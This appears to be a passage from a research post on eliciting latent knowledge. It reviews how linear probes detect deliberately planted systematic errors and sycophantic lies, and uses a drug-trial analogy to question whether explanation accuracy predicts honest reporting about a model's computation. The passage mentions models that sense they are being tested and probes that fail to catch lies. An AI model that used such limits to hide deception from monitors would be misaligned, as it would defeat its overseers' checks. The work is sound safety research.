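The argument shows that the training data allow a human simulator, but not that training will produce one. Christiano and colleagues themselves think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the system has already worked out what is going on. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*, objects to the assumption that training must find whatever exploits the reward. The contributor argues that rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, so imperfect checking doesn't by itself rule out an honest reporter.

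Friedl, Ward and colleagues (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026) prove that correct feedback can, under certain circumstances, give an AI agent an incentive to answer honestly. Nobody can give correct feedback on untested claims about computation, so this result would help with those claims only if honesty on other claims carried over to them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the model with "Bob" in its prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with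 "Bob". Because the model answers correctly for Alice, a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give.

The best probes mostly tracked the correct answer. On a scale where 0 corresponds to Bob's untruthful answers and 1 to Alice's truthful ones, they scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.89 without the shift from easy to hard questions. This is evidence that training on checkable answers can carry over to cases where the model's output is wrong. But results varied between tasks, with a score of only 0.40 on science questions, and generalization was less predictable in later layers than in middle ones. A linear probe also has much less capacity than a language model to imitate a human checker.

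Later work found clearer limits on how well probes generalize. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on "expectation-inverted lying" did worse than chance on the five kinds of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a common signal that narrower training had missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also discusses cases where a probe fails although the activations still contain the information.

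Variety in training may therefore matter more than a very low error rate on one kind of claim. *Building Better Activation Oracles* supports this view. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them, whereas a good training task improved scores broadly.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that common tests of this kind of generalization are too easy. In many of the datasets, no other feature stands out more than truth, the training examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. For each of these properties, they built datasets that lack it, and no method did reliably well on any of them. Combining methods helped only partly.

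Claims about computation may well lack all three properties. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be harder to detect than benchmark formatting, the behaviors auditors look for are often rare, and people disagree about what would make some claims about beliefs true.

### Accuracy as a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for an outcome that is slower or harder to observe. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had been shown to suppress their extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died, compared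 with 26 of 743 who received a placebo, so the drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate.

Extra heartbeats predicted death before anyone tried to suppress them. Similarly, readers with a low e_C might tend to have a low e_U as long as nobody trains them for accuracy on context claims. Training could then lower e_C without making computation claims more accurate, for example by teaching the reader to copy more of the text. It could also make computation claims less accurate, for instance if the reader stopped reporting true signals that don't fit the text but kept reporting its guesses.

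The statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate in 1989. Applied to readers, his central condition is

P(computation claim is false | e_C, training method) = P(computation claim is false | e_C)

Once we know e_C, knowing the training method should not change our estimate of e_U, the error rate for computation claims. If one reader reached an e_C of 20 percent through a factuality reward and another reached it without one, we should expect the same e_U from both. The corresponding condition failed in CAST, because patients on the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

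### A test across many readers

Researchers could check whether e_C is a good surrogate by using tested computation claims, whose error rate is e_T. They would measure both rates for many readers, apply a training method intended to lower e_C, and measure both rates again. They could then fit the line

change in e_T = α + β × change in e_C

If α were 0 and β were 0.5, a 20-point drop in e_C would predict a 10-point drop in e_T. Medical statisticians use a similar approach when they compare a treatment's effects on a surrogate and on the real outcome across many trials.

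Changes in the two error rates are more informative than their levels, since both rates might be low for some readers simply because their target models are easy to read, even if lowering one rate has no effect on the other. Each reader also needs a control that trains for the same number of steps without the new reward. Researchers should track the number and specificity of claims, because a reader can lower both error rates by writing less or being vague. The hardest part of the test would be fitting a line relating the two changes on some training methods and using it to predict the results of another, because a new method may lower e_C in a new way.

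Results from Lek and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. A judge read only an explanation of the activation at the start of a response, then predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. This measure concerns the model's behavior, though it isn't e_T. The table shows how the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed between NLAs for the same target model.

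| NLAs compared | Change in assertion risk | Change in behavior score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released to rerun | −8.9 points | −7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerun to Flow-NLA | −11.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B, released to rerun | −5.3 points | −1.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B, rerun to Flow-NLA | −17.0 points | +2.4 points |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, rerun to Flow-NLA | −8.5 points | −4.0 points |

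Assertion risk fell in all five comparisons, but the behavior score improved in only one. Each score comes from 248 conversations and could easily be off by five points, so these results are only weak evidence of harm. But they don't support the hope that making fewer errors about the text leads to better information about the model.

A proper test would need many more readers. If five independent comparisons gave a correlation of 0.8 between the changes in e_C and e_T, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 30 comparisons, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. Training 30 large NLAs from scratch would take a lot of compute, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 chips just for the reinforcement learning of one Gemma-3-27B NLA. But Bazzani and Mossing's factuality phase took a tenth as many steps as the training before it, and researchers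 could apply it to existing NLAs.
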